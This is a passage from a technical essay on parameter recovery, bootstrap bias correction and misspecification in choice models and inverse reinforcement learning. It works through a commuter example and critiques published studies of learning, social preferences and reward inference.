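corrected estimate = θ̂ − estimated bias = 2θ̂ − θ̄*

standard error = √( Σ (θ̂*_b − θ̄*)² / (B − 1) )

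If the fit is 3 and the refits average 3.2, the procedure seems to add 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 2.8.

Suppose the traveler's fitted log-odds are 3 for ten minutes and 1 for a pound, each from 50 choices. In this simple case, algebra gives a good idea of what the refits will do. If p is the probability of the better option and n the number of choices, then to a second-order approximation

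bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2 · n · p · (1 − p))

standard error ≈ 1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

For the ten minutes, the bias is about +0.20 and the standard error about 0.67. For the pound, they are about +0.02 and 0.32.

The bias is positive because log-odds rise more and more steeply as p approaches one. A synthetic traveler with log-odds of 3 takes the slower route 2.4 times in 50 on average. Two slow choices give an estimate of 3.18. One fewer slow choice raises the estimate by 0.71, to 3.89, but one more lowers it by only 0.43, to 2.75. Roughly balanced errors in the count therefore make the estimate too high on average.

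The bootstrap results also depend on how the program handles the 8.8 percent of synthetic data sets that contain no slow choice, because the maximum likelihood estimate for those sets is infinite.

| Treatment of records with no slow choice | Mean refit | SD of refits | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.05 | 0.58 | 2.95 |
| Stop the search at 5 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| Stop the search at 10 | 3.66 | 2.05 | 2.34 |
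| Add half a choice to each count | 2.99 | 0.68 | 3.01 |

The first three rows use the same choices and the same likelihood, but the corrected estimates range from 2.34 to 2.95. The last row changes the estimator by adding half a choice to both counts. This mildly penalizes extreme values, so 50 fast choices out of 50 give log(50.5/0.5), or 4.6. It keeps every estimate finite and removes nearly all of the bias, which is better than correcting a biased estimate afterwards.

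### The price of ten minutes

Bias and noise in the weights both affect their ratio. The fitted log-odds imply that ten minutes is worth £3. With the search stopped at 5, the median refit is about £3.10, but only about 90 percent of the refits fall between £1.70 and £6.80. Correcting both weights for bias gives 2.78 / 0.98, or £2.84, which lowers the estimate by 16 pence, much less than the spread of the refits.

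The average of the refitted prices of time would be a poor summary because a few extreme values can dominate it. In about 4 of every 10,000 data sets, the synthetic traveler takes the cheaper route half the time or less, so her fitted weight on money is zero or negative and the price of time is infinite or negative. It is also common for the fitted weight to be positive but near zero, which produces a huge price.

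Error in the estimated weight on money accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the price. Its standard error is smaller than that of the weight on time, but larger relative to the weight itself (0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.67 out of 3). Fifty more choices about money would cut the approximate standard error of the price from £1.17 to £0.95, compared with £1.07 for fifty more choices about time.

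### When the correction fails

For the pound, the correction is hardly worth making. The bias of 0.02 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.32, and 100 refits are too few to measure it. Corrections are useful when the bias is a sizable fraction of the noise, or when the researcher averages over many people.

The formula also requires the bias at the fitted value to be close to the bias at the true value. Suppose the traveler's true log-odds are 3, but she took the slower route only once in her 50 real choices, so the fitted value is 3.89. Of the synthetic records generated with log-odds of 3.89, 36 percent contain no slow choice. The corrected estimate is 3.72 if the search stops at 5 and 1.90 if it stops at 10, and the second figure is mostly a result of the search limit.

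Bootstrap bias correction is even less reliable when the estimate lies on a bound. If the traveler never took the slower route and the search stopped at 5, the generating value is 5 and no refit can exceed it. About 71 percent of the refits return 5, and the mean is 4.65. The bootstrap estimate of bias is therefore negative, and correcting for it raises the estimate to 5.35, even though 5 was only the search limit. It is more sensible to report that her log-odds are high and that these choices set no upper limit on them.

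A bootstrap can miss an estimator's bias when the estimator can return only a few values. O'Briant shows that one early IRL method, based on linear programming, can only estimate a payoff as −1, 0 or 1. If a grid cell's true payoff is 0.5, the estimate is off by at least 0.5 however much data there is. But a bootstrap from the fitted payoffs simulates behavior using only those three values, which the method may recover perfectly. Generating values spread over a wider range would expose the error.

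### Failed searches and shared approximations

A search that stops too early leaves its estimates near the starting points. If those points cluster around zero, the weights come out too small on average. Researchers can sometimes detect this without simulating data. When one model is a special case of another, the larger model must fit the same data at least as well, so a worse fit means the search failed. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used this test on a network of 526 related models. They repeated the fits, using the best parameters of smaller models as starting points for larger ones, until only trivial violations remained.

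The bootstrap also misses errors that the simulation and the refit share. In the earlier example of a planner that ignored the next day, the bootstrap estimate of bias would be close to zero, although the fitted weight was twice the correct value.

### Accepting bias to reduce noise

Shrinkage is a bias that researchers introduce on purpose. Suppose people's true log-odds for the pound have a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.25, and each person's estimate has an error SD of 0.5. The best linear estimate keeps only a fraction of each person's distance from the group average:

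fraction kept = 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.2

Shrinkage changes a raw estimate of 2 to 1.2. For someone whose true value is 1.5, the shrunken estimates average 1.1, a bias of −0.4. But across the group, the typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.22, because shrinkage removes mostly noise.

The bootstrap correction partly undoes this shrinkage. When data are simulated from an estimate of 1.2, the refits average 1.04, so the correction adds the difference and raises the estimate to 1.36. This reduces the bias for people far from the average, but the typical error across the group rises slightly, to 0.24.

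A hierarchical fit can improve the correlation between estimates and true values because it shrinks the least certain estimates the most. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction would leave the correlation unchanged. If a traveler never chose the slow option, the hierarchical fit gives her a moderate value instead of one at the bound. The estimate for a traveler with many slow and many fast choices changes little.

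Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, measured how much this matters in practice. They had 40 healthy people play a card game twice, a week apart, and analyzed data from 38. On each of 160 trials, participants chose between two cards. One card won 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the cards swapped roles five times. The preferred model had a learning rate and two sensitivities, which scale the effect of wins and losses.

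The researchers fitted the model by maximum likelihood, with a weak prior that was the same for every data set, and with a prior estimated from the group. They scored each method by the intraclass correlation between sessions, which is 1 if everyone gets the same estimate twice and near 0 if the differences between people don't persist. They also simulated 100 data sets from the fitted parameters and repeated the comparison on those, with these average results:

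| Parameter | Maximum likelihood | Weak prior | Group prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wins | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity to losses | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Learning rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The simulation somewhat favors the group prior because the generating values came from a fit with that prior and so follow the kind of distribution it assumes. But the methods ranked in the same order on the real sessions, where agreement was very poor for maximum likelihood and fair to excellent for the group prior. When Waltmann and colleagues split the variance of the estimates into parts, the share due to error was largest for maximum likelihood and smallest for the group prior.

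Agreement between sessions can also be too high. The best scores came from fitting both sessions together, which lets a person's estimate for one week draw on data from the other. For example, on a simpler measure, the share of trials on which people chose the better card, the correlation between sessions was 0.41 for the raw shares and 0.66 for estimates from a joint model. A calculation from the variances inside the joint model, which accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate, gave 0.53.

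To find out which estimate to trust, the researchers simulated 500 data sets with a true correlation between sessions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For yes-or-no choices like these, raw averages and separate fits gave correlations well below the true value, while estimates from joint fits gave correlations moderately above it. The calculation from the variances showed no obvious bias.

A clinic that tests one patient has no group data from which to estimate a prior. Waltmann and colleagues suggest taking the prior from a reference sample, as makers of psychological tests do with their norms. But the patient may not belong to the reference population. Suppose the reference group's log-odds for a pound have a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.5, and the patient is indifferent to money, with log-odds of 0. Estimates for this patient, each based on 50 choices, would average about 0.25. The clinic could measure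 this bias by simulating patients who are unlike the reference sample.

### Estimators that discount surprising choices

Another way to reduce noise is to give less weight to choices that are very improbable under the model. People sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention, and such choices can strongly affect maximum likelihood estimates. *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* (Guo, Roelofs and Figner, 2025) tested alternatives to maximum likelihood on 200 synthetic people, who in one task chose 60 times between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The researchers replaced between 0 and 25 percent of the choices with coin flips, refitted the model, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

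When no choices were made by coin flip, maximum likelihood estimates of the inverse temperature, which measures how consistently people choose, had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values. When 5 percent of choices (three out of 60) were made by coin flip, the correlation fell to 0.37. The correlation for the discount rate, which measures impatience, stayed at about 0.70. A few careless choices can therefore make estimates of consistency much less reliable while barely affecting estimates of preferences.

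One of the alternatives replaces the logarithm in the log-likelihood with

log_t(p) = (p^(1 − t) − 1) / (1 − t)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. As t approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary logarithm. A choice with a probability of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, but lowers this sum by only 3.7 if t = 0.8. With that setting and 5 percent coin flips, the inverse temperature was recovered at 0.67 instead of 0.37.

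The improvement comes with a bias that correlations don't detect. If people follow the softmax rule exactly and data are unlimited, the fitted odds raised to the power t equal the true odds, so the fitted log-odds are the true ones divided by t. For the traveler, t = 0.8 turns 3 and 1 into 3.75 and 1.25. Her price for ten minutes is still £3, but she looks 25 percent more consistent than she is. Refitting simulated choices would reveal this bias, but the usual correction overshoots. With a fit of 3.75, the refits average 4.69, and subtracting the difference from the original fit gives 2.81. Multiplying the fit by 0.8 gives exactly 3.

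The method doesn't help every design, either. If 5 percent of the traveler's choices are coin flips, maximum likelihood tends toward log-odds of 2.59 and 0.94, and a price of £2.75. The alternative with t = 0.8 gives 3.23 and 1.18, and the same price. All her choices about time have the same predicted probability, so a careless choice looks the same as an ordinary choice of the slower option. The method needs some choices where one option is so much better that almost no one would deliberately pick the other.

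Some of the comparisons in Guo and colleagues need rechecking. For a learning task in which 5 percent of choices are coin flips, they rate generalized cross entropy, with a setting of 0.2, as the best loss function. Minimizing it is algebraically the same as minimizing log_t with t = 0.8, yet they report recovery of the inverse temperature as 0.77 for generalized cross entropy and 0.60 for log_t. All four recovery figures for generalized cross entropy, one per parameter, are identical to those without coin flips, so a copying error seems likely.

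The same pair of functions also gives different results for statistical power, measured as how often a study would detect a medium difference in learning rates between two groups. With 5 percent of choices made by coin flip, the reported power was 0.29 for one function and 0.59 for the other. For maximum likelihood, it fell from 0.93 to 0.09. A fall is plausible, but its size is worth checking with a second simulation.

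### A social-preference model with seven parameters

Stanley and colleagues used recovery and the bootstrap to decide which of their results to believe. In their experiment, 73 students repeatedly chose between two pairs of payoffs for themselves and another player, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5 points. The researchers compared 526 reward models and selected one with seven parameters. Four are weights for self-interest, altruism, envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead). The other three are exponents that set how fast the effect of a payoff, or of a gap between payoffs, grows with its size.

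The recovery check used the best model of each size from one parameter to nine. It drew parameters evenly from the allowed range for 73 synthetic choosers, simulated 60 games for each, and refitted the models.

| Number of parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery correlation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

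Recovery tends to get worse as parameters are added, because the same sixty choices must be used to estimate all of them. But recovery of the guilt weight rose from 0.19 with six parameters to 0.60 with seven, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-parameter model fixes the weight on self-interest at 1, its highest allowed value, while the seven-parameter model draws it from −1 to 1. When the self-interest weight is often near zero, guilt has more influence on the choices and is easier to measure. Real students had an average self-interest weight of 0.68, so 0.60 may be too optimistic for them.

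Failed searches may also account for some of the decline, since larger models are harder to fit. The recovery check used the standard search, without the repeated passes and borrowed starting points that the researchers used on the real data, so the full procedure might do better.

A group average can be precise even when the individual estimates are poor. If 73 travelers all have log-odds of 3, the standard error of their average is about 0.67 / √73, or 0.08, compared with 0.67 for one traveler. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias of 0.20, which is now more than twice the standard error. A bootstrap correction is therefore most useful for large groups.

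Stanley and colleagues treated the 73 fitted sets of parameters as true, simulated several data sets from each, and compared the average refitted parameters with the average original ones. They report 20 simulated data sets per person in the text but 16 iterations in the figure caption. The difference hardly matters, because if one person's error is about as large as the spread between people, even 16 data sets for each of 73 people are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03 of that spread.

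They report each bias as a fraction of the SD of the fitted values. The table converts it into the parameter's own units and subtracts it from the average.

| Parameter | Recovery | Average fit | Bias in SDs | Bias in units | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.75 |
| Altruism | 0.86 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Envy | 0.71 | 0.02 | no figure in the text | | |
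| Guilt | 0.60 | 0.26 | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| Exponent for self-interest | 0.39 | 0.83 | +0.31 | +0.23 | 0.60 |
| Exponent for altruism | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| Exponent for envy and guilt | 0.37 | 1.38 | −0.37 | −0.26 | 1.64 |

Guilt has a worse recovery correlation than altruism but a much smaller bias, so a researcher can't use recovery correlations to judge which averages to trust. The two exponents with the worst recovery are biased in opposite directions, both toward 1. That is the middle of their allowed range (0.02 to 2), and a small penalty in the fitting procedure also pulls them there. When the choices provide little information about an exponent, its refitted values scatter across the range and their average moves toward the center. Stanley and colleagues reasonably conclude that the true exponents are further from 1 than the fitted ones.

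The penalty pulls the self-interest weight toward 1, so it can't explain a downward bias. The upper bound of 1 may be the cause. Many students have weights close to it, so their refitted weights can be too low by much more than they can be too high.

One of the main findings is that guilt outweighs envy, the reverse of what most earlier studies found. The text doesn't include a bias estimate for envy, but bias seems unlikely to explain this result. The fits would have to underestimate envy by about 0.65 SDs to account for the gap, well beyond any bias in the table.

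The results for altruism are more fragile. Its bias of −0.18 SDs is about as large as average altruism itself, though Stanley and colleagues call it acceptable. When synthetic choosers had an average altruism of 0.05, the recovered average was almost exactly zero. Correcting for this bias roughly doubles the estimate of average altruism and lowers the ratio of average self-interest to average altruism from 14.5 to 7.9.

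Their headline result is that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure averages the individual ratios of the 30 choosers with positive weights on both, and it has the same weakness as the traveler's average price: anyone whose altruism weight is near zero has a very large ratio, which pulls up the average. The same 30 people gave self-interest 75.5 percent of the combined weight on average, or a ratio of about three to one. Self-interest clearly dominates under any of these calculations, but the data don't support a particular multiple.

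Noise also distorts the estimated share of people beyond a threshold. A third of the choosers had a negative estimated altruism weight, which the paper presents as a sign that spite is more common than earlier work suggested. But if everyone's true weight were 0.1 and the errors were normally distributed with an SD of 0.2, about 31 percent of the estimates would still be negative. Some of the students probably were spiteful, but counting negative estimates overstates how many if the errors are large. The bootstrap could measure this overstatement by counting how often a synthetic chooser with a positive weight gets a negative estimate when the model is refitted.

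### Correlations with traits

Researchers often want to relate a fitted parameter to age, symptoms or brain activity. Independent errors shrink the expected correlation in proportion to the recovery correlation, which is called attenuation (see the section on scoring). The recovery correlation has to come from synthetic people who differ as much as the real ones do. If it is 0.60, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.24. If the questionnaire that measures the trait also correlates at only 0.90 with the trait itself, the expected correlation falls to 0.22. Waltmann and colleagues stress this point because brain scans and symptom scales often have reliability problems too.

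Retest and recovery correlations are on different scales, so comparing them directly can mislead. If two sessions have independent errors of the same size, their estimates correlate at the square of the recovery correlation. A recovery correlation of 0.60 therefore corresponds to the same amount of noise as a retest correlation of 0.36.

A researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.60, but the uncertainty grows by the same factor. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.42. After the division, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.69.

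Attenuation makes it hard to interpret a missing correlation. The students in the social-preference study also predicted other players' choices, and Stanley and colleagues fitted the same seven parameters to those predictions. No parameter fitted to a student's own choices correlated significantly with the matching parameter fitted to that student's predictions, and the researchers found no support for the idea that people project their preferences onto strangers. But if recovery of the guilt weight were 0.60 for both choices and predictions, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 0.14. With 73 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate projection.

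Estimation errors can also create correlations between parameters if the errors are themselves correlated. In the same study, choosers with a higher weight on self-interest had a lower exponent for it, with a correlation of −0.45. The two parameters partly substitute for each other, so a fit that overestimates one will tend to underestimate the other. For a gain of two points, for example, a weight of 0.68 with an exponent of 0.83 gives a value of 1.21, and so does a weight of 0.50 with an exponent of 1.27. Before computing the correlations, the researchers also rescaled each person's parameters so that their absolute values summed to one, which by itself tends to make one parameter fall when another rises.

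A modified bootstrap could separate these effects from real differences between people. The researcher would shuffle each parameter's fitted values among the 73 choosers, so that the generating values are unrelated, then simulate, refit and rescale as before. If the refits still show a correlation near −0.45, the fitting procedure is enough to explain the original correlation.

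## Why good recovery cannot show that the model is right

A recovery check can show that an estimator is biased, noisy or unable to separate two parameters, but not that the model describes the person, because the simulation uses almost no information about that person.

### What passes from the real data to the simulation

Let D be the real record of choices and θ̂ the parameter values fitted to it. In the check, we generate a synthetic record D* from the model with parameters θ̂, then fit the model to D* to get new estimates. The argument has four steps.

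1. To draw D*, the computer needs the model, the design and θ̂. It uses nothing else from D.
2. Once the design and θ̂ are fixed, every possible synthetic record therefore has the same probability whatever the rest of D looks like: p(D* | θ̂, D) = p(D* | θ̂).
3. The refitted values depend only on D*, so the same is true of them, and of any score that compares them with θ̂.
4. Now take two people with the same fitted values, one who follows the model and one who doesn't. Good recovery is exactly as probable for one as for the other.

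The refits are independent of the real data given the fitted values, so successful recovery gives anyone who already knows those values no reason to become more confident in the model.

Suppose two travelers each choose 50 times between a faster and a slower route at the same price, and each takes the faster one 43 times. The first traveler's seven slow trips are scattered through the record, while the second's all come at the end. Under a softmax model with fixed weights, every order of the choices is equally likely, so all seven slow trips would come at the end in about one in 100 million such records. Something evidently changed for the second traveler. But both fits give log(43/7), or 1.82, and both simulations use that value, so we can't tell from the refits which traveler they came from.

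Some recovery checks use more from the real data than the fitted values. A check based on a hierarchical fit also uses the group distribution, and a check on sequential behavior may reuse the real sequence of states. The argument then applies to people who share these as well as the fitted values. If the generating values come from a grid, the check uses less from the real data, and the researcher could run all of it before anyone took part in the study.

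### A traveler who sometimes chooses at random

Suppose a traveler has log-odds of 3 for ten minutes and 1 for a pound when she pays attention. On a fifth of her choices she is distracted and picks either route with equal probability. The researcher's model has no such lapses. Her choice rates are

faster route: 0.8 · 0.953 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.862

cheaper route: 0.8 · 0.731 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.685

As her choices accumulate, the fit converges to the log-odds that reproduce these rates, which are log(0.862/0.138), or 1.83, and log(0.685/0.315), or 0.78. Statisticians call such limits pseudo-true values. In general, the pseudo-true value is the θ that maximizes

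E[ log p(choice | θ) ]

where E averages over the choices that the real process produces. The same θ minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The econometrician Halbert White analyzed this limit in an influential paper of 1982. If the model is correct and identifiable, the pseudo-true value is the true value. Otherwise the estimate still settles down as data accumulate, but it may settle on the wrong number.

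The fitted ratio of the weights is 2.36 instead of 3. If value rises in proportion to money, the researcher values ten minutes at £2.36, while the traveler's attentive choices imply £3. The ratio shrinks because lapses lower the fitted log-odds most when her preference is strong. However much better a route is, she takes it at most 90 percent of the time, so the fitted log-odds can't exceed log(9), or 2.20. If her true log-odds for time doubled to 6, the fitted value would rise only from 1.83 to 2.18.

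Recovery from 1.83 and 0.78 succeeds, even though her lapses have made the estimate wrong. With 50 choices of each kind, the approximate formulas from the previous section give a bias of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.41 for the first value, and 0.02 and 0.30 for the second. The lapses also make the recovery check look better. For time, the bias and standard error are smaller than the 0.20 and 0.67 found for log-odds of 3, and the share of synthetic records with no slow choices falls from 8.8 percent to below 0.1 percent.

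Coverage shows the same gap. In synthetic records generated from 1.83, the standard 95 percent interval contains the generating value about 96 percent of the time. In records from the real traveler, it contains 3 only about 29 percent of the time. More data would lower the second figure, because the interval narrows around 1.83. With 500 choices, it would almost never contain 3.

The researcher can't find the problem by checking how well the model fits these choices either, because two weights can reproduce two choice rates exactly, whatever process produced them. The researcher needs a new kind of choice to test the model. If one route is both ten minutes faster and a pound cheaper, the model adds the two log-odds and predicts that the traveler takes it 93.1 percent of the time. Her log-odds when attentive are 4, but with the lapses she takes it only 88.6 percent of the time.

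| Route on offer, compared with the alternative | Fitted model | Traveler |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes faster, same price | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| A pound cheaper, same time | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten minutes faster and a pound cheaper | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Ten minutes faster and £2.70 dearer | 43.5% | 56.0% |

The last row matters in practice because a planner who trusted the fit would wrongly conclude that ten minutes aren't worth £2.70 to this traveler.

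A small test could easily miss the lapses. Even if the researcher knew the model's prediction exactly, they would need about 280 choices that offer both benefits, or about 120 choices at £2.70, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

### Other signs of a wrong model

Strange fitted values sometimes reveal a bad model. Log-odds of 1.83, for example, imply that the traveler gives up ten minutes for nothing on about one trip in seven, which might well make a researcher suspect lapses. But the researcher has that number before simulating anything, and getting 1.83 again from simulated data doesn't make it any more or less strange.

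A better reply is that the researcher can check the model using the spread of the refits. If the model is right, the refits should vary about as much as the estimates would if the researcher could repeat the study with the same person. The researcher can also estimate that variation by drawing whole weeks of real choices at random, with replacement, and fitting the model to each new collection. A clear difference between the two spreads suggests that the model is wrong.

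Suppose the traveler makes five choices about time in each of ten weeks, and in a fifth of the weeks she is distracted for all five. Her overall rate is still 86.2 percent, but the distracted weeks make her record vary more than the model allows. The refits give a standard error of about 0.41, while resampling weeks would give about 0.59. White's 1982 paper includes a formal test based on a similar comparison, made with formulas instead of resampling.

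This test would miss the original lapses if they fall on isolated choices. Both methods would then give about 0.41, because the record would vary as expected for someone with a constant rate of 86.2 percent. Ten weeks are also too few to measure the spread well. When the comparison does detect a problem, it is because resampling uses the real choices, and the refits alone would look the same whether or not there was a problem.

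Failed recovery is a reason not to use the estimates, although neither failure nor success is evidence about whether the model is right. Even if a traveler with log-odds of 8 for time follows the softmax rule perfectly, 50 choices couldn't distinguish 8 from 6. A researcher who wants to report the traveler's log-odds needs recovery to succeed, however good the evidence for the model is.

### A claim in a travel study

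Published papers sometimes claim more than recovery can show. Sfeir and colleagues, whose model of route choice sorts people into classes of learners, write that successful recovery is evidence that "the cognitive assumptions hold when applied to real data". They also conclude that the model is identifiable and that the code works, which recovery does support, at least for the parameter values they simulated. Finally, they conclude that their interpretation of the parameters is valid and not an artifact of estimation or of the model's specification. Recovery can help to rule out an artifact of estimation, but not one of specification.

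The synthetic data sets in their recovery check copied the design of the experiment and the participants' demographic characteristics. The parameter values came from fixed distributions, such as a uniform distribution from 0.05 to 0.95 for the learning rates. The simulation used none of the 83 participants' choices, so the recovery results would have been the same if all 83 had chosen at random.

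Elsewhere the paper describes recovery as a form of internal validation that can't replace a test on an independent sample, and it says that the exercise validates recovery and implementation. The sentence about cognitive assumptions therefore looks more like a slip than a basis for the paper's conclusions.

The paper's evidence about the model's assumptions comes from the real choices. Sfeir and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters; lower is better. Their preferred model, with three classes of learners, has a BIC of 1,740, compared with 1,776 for a three-class model without learning. This supports the idea that people learned from their trips, but it doesn't confirm every detail of how the model describes learning. Sfeir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have learned how variable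 the travel times were, or grown used to a route, and that their model leaves both out.

The recovery check used a version with only two classes of learners, and most of its parameters had recovery correlations above 0.8. This version has 18 parameters, as does the model with three classes and no learning, so their fits are directly comparable. Despite the good recovery, the model without learning fitted the participants' real choices better, with a log-likelihood of −848 against −870 for the two-class learning model.

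### One reward model for 73 people

After their first simulations, Stanley and colleagues wrote that showing a model is internally sound does not show that it describes people. They later asked whether the seven-parameter reward model they had selected from 526 candidates was enough for all 73 students.

To find out, they searched for the pair of forms that fit best when each student is assigned the better-fitting form of the two. One was the original winner, which mainly compares what each player would get under the two options. The other compares each payoff with 3, the midpoint of the range, and has separate weights for payoffs below 3. This midpoint form fit 37 of the 73 students better than the original winner did.

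The original model's recovery figures are no worse for those 37 students than for anyone else with the same fitted values. The two forms also predict noticeably different choices. Stanley and colleagues measured the average difference in predicted choice probabilities between pairs of candidate forms, and the difference for this pair was at about the 90th percentile.

The number 37 somewhat overstates the problem. Both forms have seven parameters, so each student is assigned to whichever fits better, even if only slightly, and some will have been assigned to the midpoint model by chance. Giving every student their own best form yields the largest possible improvement over random guessing. The original winner alone achieves 95.4 percent of that improvement, and adding the midpoint model raises the figure to 98.1 percent. One form is a reasonable summary of the group, but interpreting one student's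 guilt or altruism weight is risky without checking which form fits that student.

Leaving a motive out of the model has a similar effect. Stanley and colleagues warn that the estimates can then be "stable but conceptually misleading". Suppose a chooser divides a fixed total and is ahead of the other player. Handing over one point gives the other player one more and shrinks the gap by two. If utility is linear, an altruism weight of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a guilt weight of 0.1. If we fit a model that includes guilt but not altruism to the choices of someone with that altruism weight, we would estimate a guilt weight of 0.1. With enough choices, we would also recover 0.1 from data simulated with the fitted model.

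### Pairs of rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without assumptions about how people plan, there is no limit to how far a wrong model could mislead a researcher about what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into behavior. An observer who knows the behavior π perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

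Every reward belongs to some such pair, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann list other pairs that fit. In one, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Another reverses both, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and whatever the person does earns −1.

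The same reversal applies to the traveler. In the ordinary model, β is 1 and her weights are 3 and 1. In a mirror model, β is −1, so she tends to pick what she values least, and her weights are −3 and −1. Both models predict the same choices. Whenever the ordinary refit returns 3.18 and 0.75, the mirror refit returns −3.18 and −0.75, so the recovery correlations and RMSE are identical. But an assistant that relied on the mirror model would send her down slow, expensive roads.

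Watching her in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the mirror model reproduces her behavior in all of them. This makes it worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which changes in the environment can often resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that it can also lead to high regret. Whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits the behavior makes the assistant's regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

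Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help identify the right pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a planner on its reward yields the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. A short program can build the odd pairs above directly from the behavior, which makes them about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases takes a longer program, and reversing the signs of both reward and planner adds almost nothing to its length. Program length depends on the programming language, and they concede that their claim fails in some contrived languages.

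In practice, we dismiss the mirror model because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from neither the traveler's choices nor a recovery check. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that any method for inferring rewards must include some.

The alternatives that matter in practice are more ordinary, such as lapses or a limited planning horizon. Real behavior can often separate these, as the choices offering both benefits did. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual assumption that people plan over the full horizon with a limited planning depth that changes with the situation. They fitted this model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway, then tested it on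 held-out episodes. People took the action the model rated most probable 64.7 percent of the time on the road crossing and 71.8 percent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for the standard model.

The gains support the new planner because they come from real behavior that neither model was fitted to. They don't show that the standard model's rewards were wrong. Kim and colleagues report that the rewards learned under the two assumptions were consistent with each other.

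### How small errors distort rewards

The standard choice models of IRL don't match people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that they are wrong in most applications. The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this mathematically. Let f be the model that the researcher assumes and g the process that actually turns the person's reward R* into behavior. With unlimited data, the researcher arrives at a reward R_h for which

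f(R_h) = g(R*)

For the distracted traveler, g includes lapses and f doesn't, R* has weights of 3 and 1, and R_h has weights of 1.83 and 0.78. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g with tolerance ε if the distance between R_h and R* is at most ε for every R*. They also require that f can reproduce any behavior that g produces. This requirement holds when the traveler faces only the two original kinds of choice but fails once some choices offer both benefits, so those choices can expose the error.

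Their measure of distance ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and overall scale. It ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one reward is the reverse of the other. For the two original kinds of choice, the distance between the traveler's true and inferred rewards is about 0.04, so random lapses do little harm here by this measure.

Other small errors have much larger effects. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a traveler's log-odds of choosing the faster route are 0.1 when it saves ten minutes, so she takes it 52.5 percent of the time. Now suppose that on 6 percent of her choices she takes whichever route her phone lists first, and the phone always lists the slower one first. She then takes the faster route 49.3 percent of the time. Her behavior has changed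 by only about three percentage points, but fitting a model that omits this habit would give a weight on saving time with the wrong sign, as if she preferred the slower route. With enough choices, recovery from that reversed weight would still be excellent.

If she is nearly indifferent to time, the mistake does her little harm. But the log-odds are the product of β and the weight, so someone who cares a great deal about time and chooses very erratically could also have log-odds of 0.1. For that person, a reversed reward would be a serious error.

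Skalse and Abate also consider models that have the right form but a wrong parameter value, such as an incorrect discount factor. In the earlier example of ten minutes saved tomorrow, suppose the traveler's weight is 4.5 and her discount factor is 0.6. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a weight of 3. If the simulation and the refit both use 0.9, the check recovers 3.

### The same parameter in different tasks

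Pseudo-true values depend on the design. If the researcher fits the model to equal numbers of the distracted traveler's three kinds of choices (time, money and both together), the log-odds converge to 1.64 and 0.67 instead of 1.83 and 0.78. A correct model would converge to the same values under both designs. Two studies of this traveler could therefore produce different estimates even though both show excellent recovery.

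Something like this may happen with learning rates. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. They chose the best model for each task by comparing many candidates and checking that simulations reproduced what people did. A person's decision noise parameter in one task partly predicted their noise parameter in another. They found no evidence of this for learning rates, and some parameters changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

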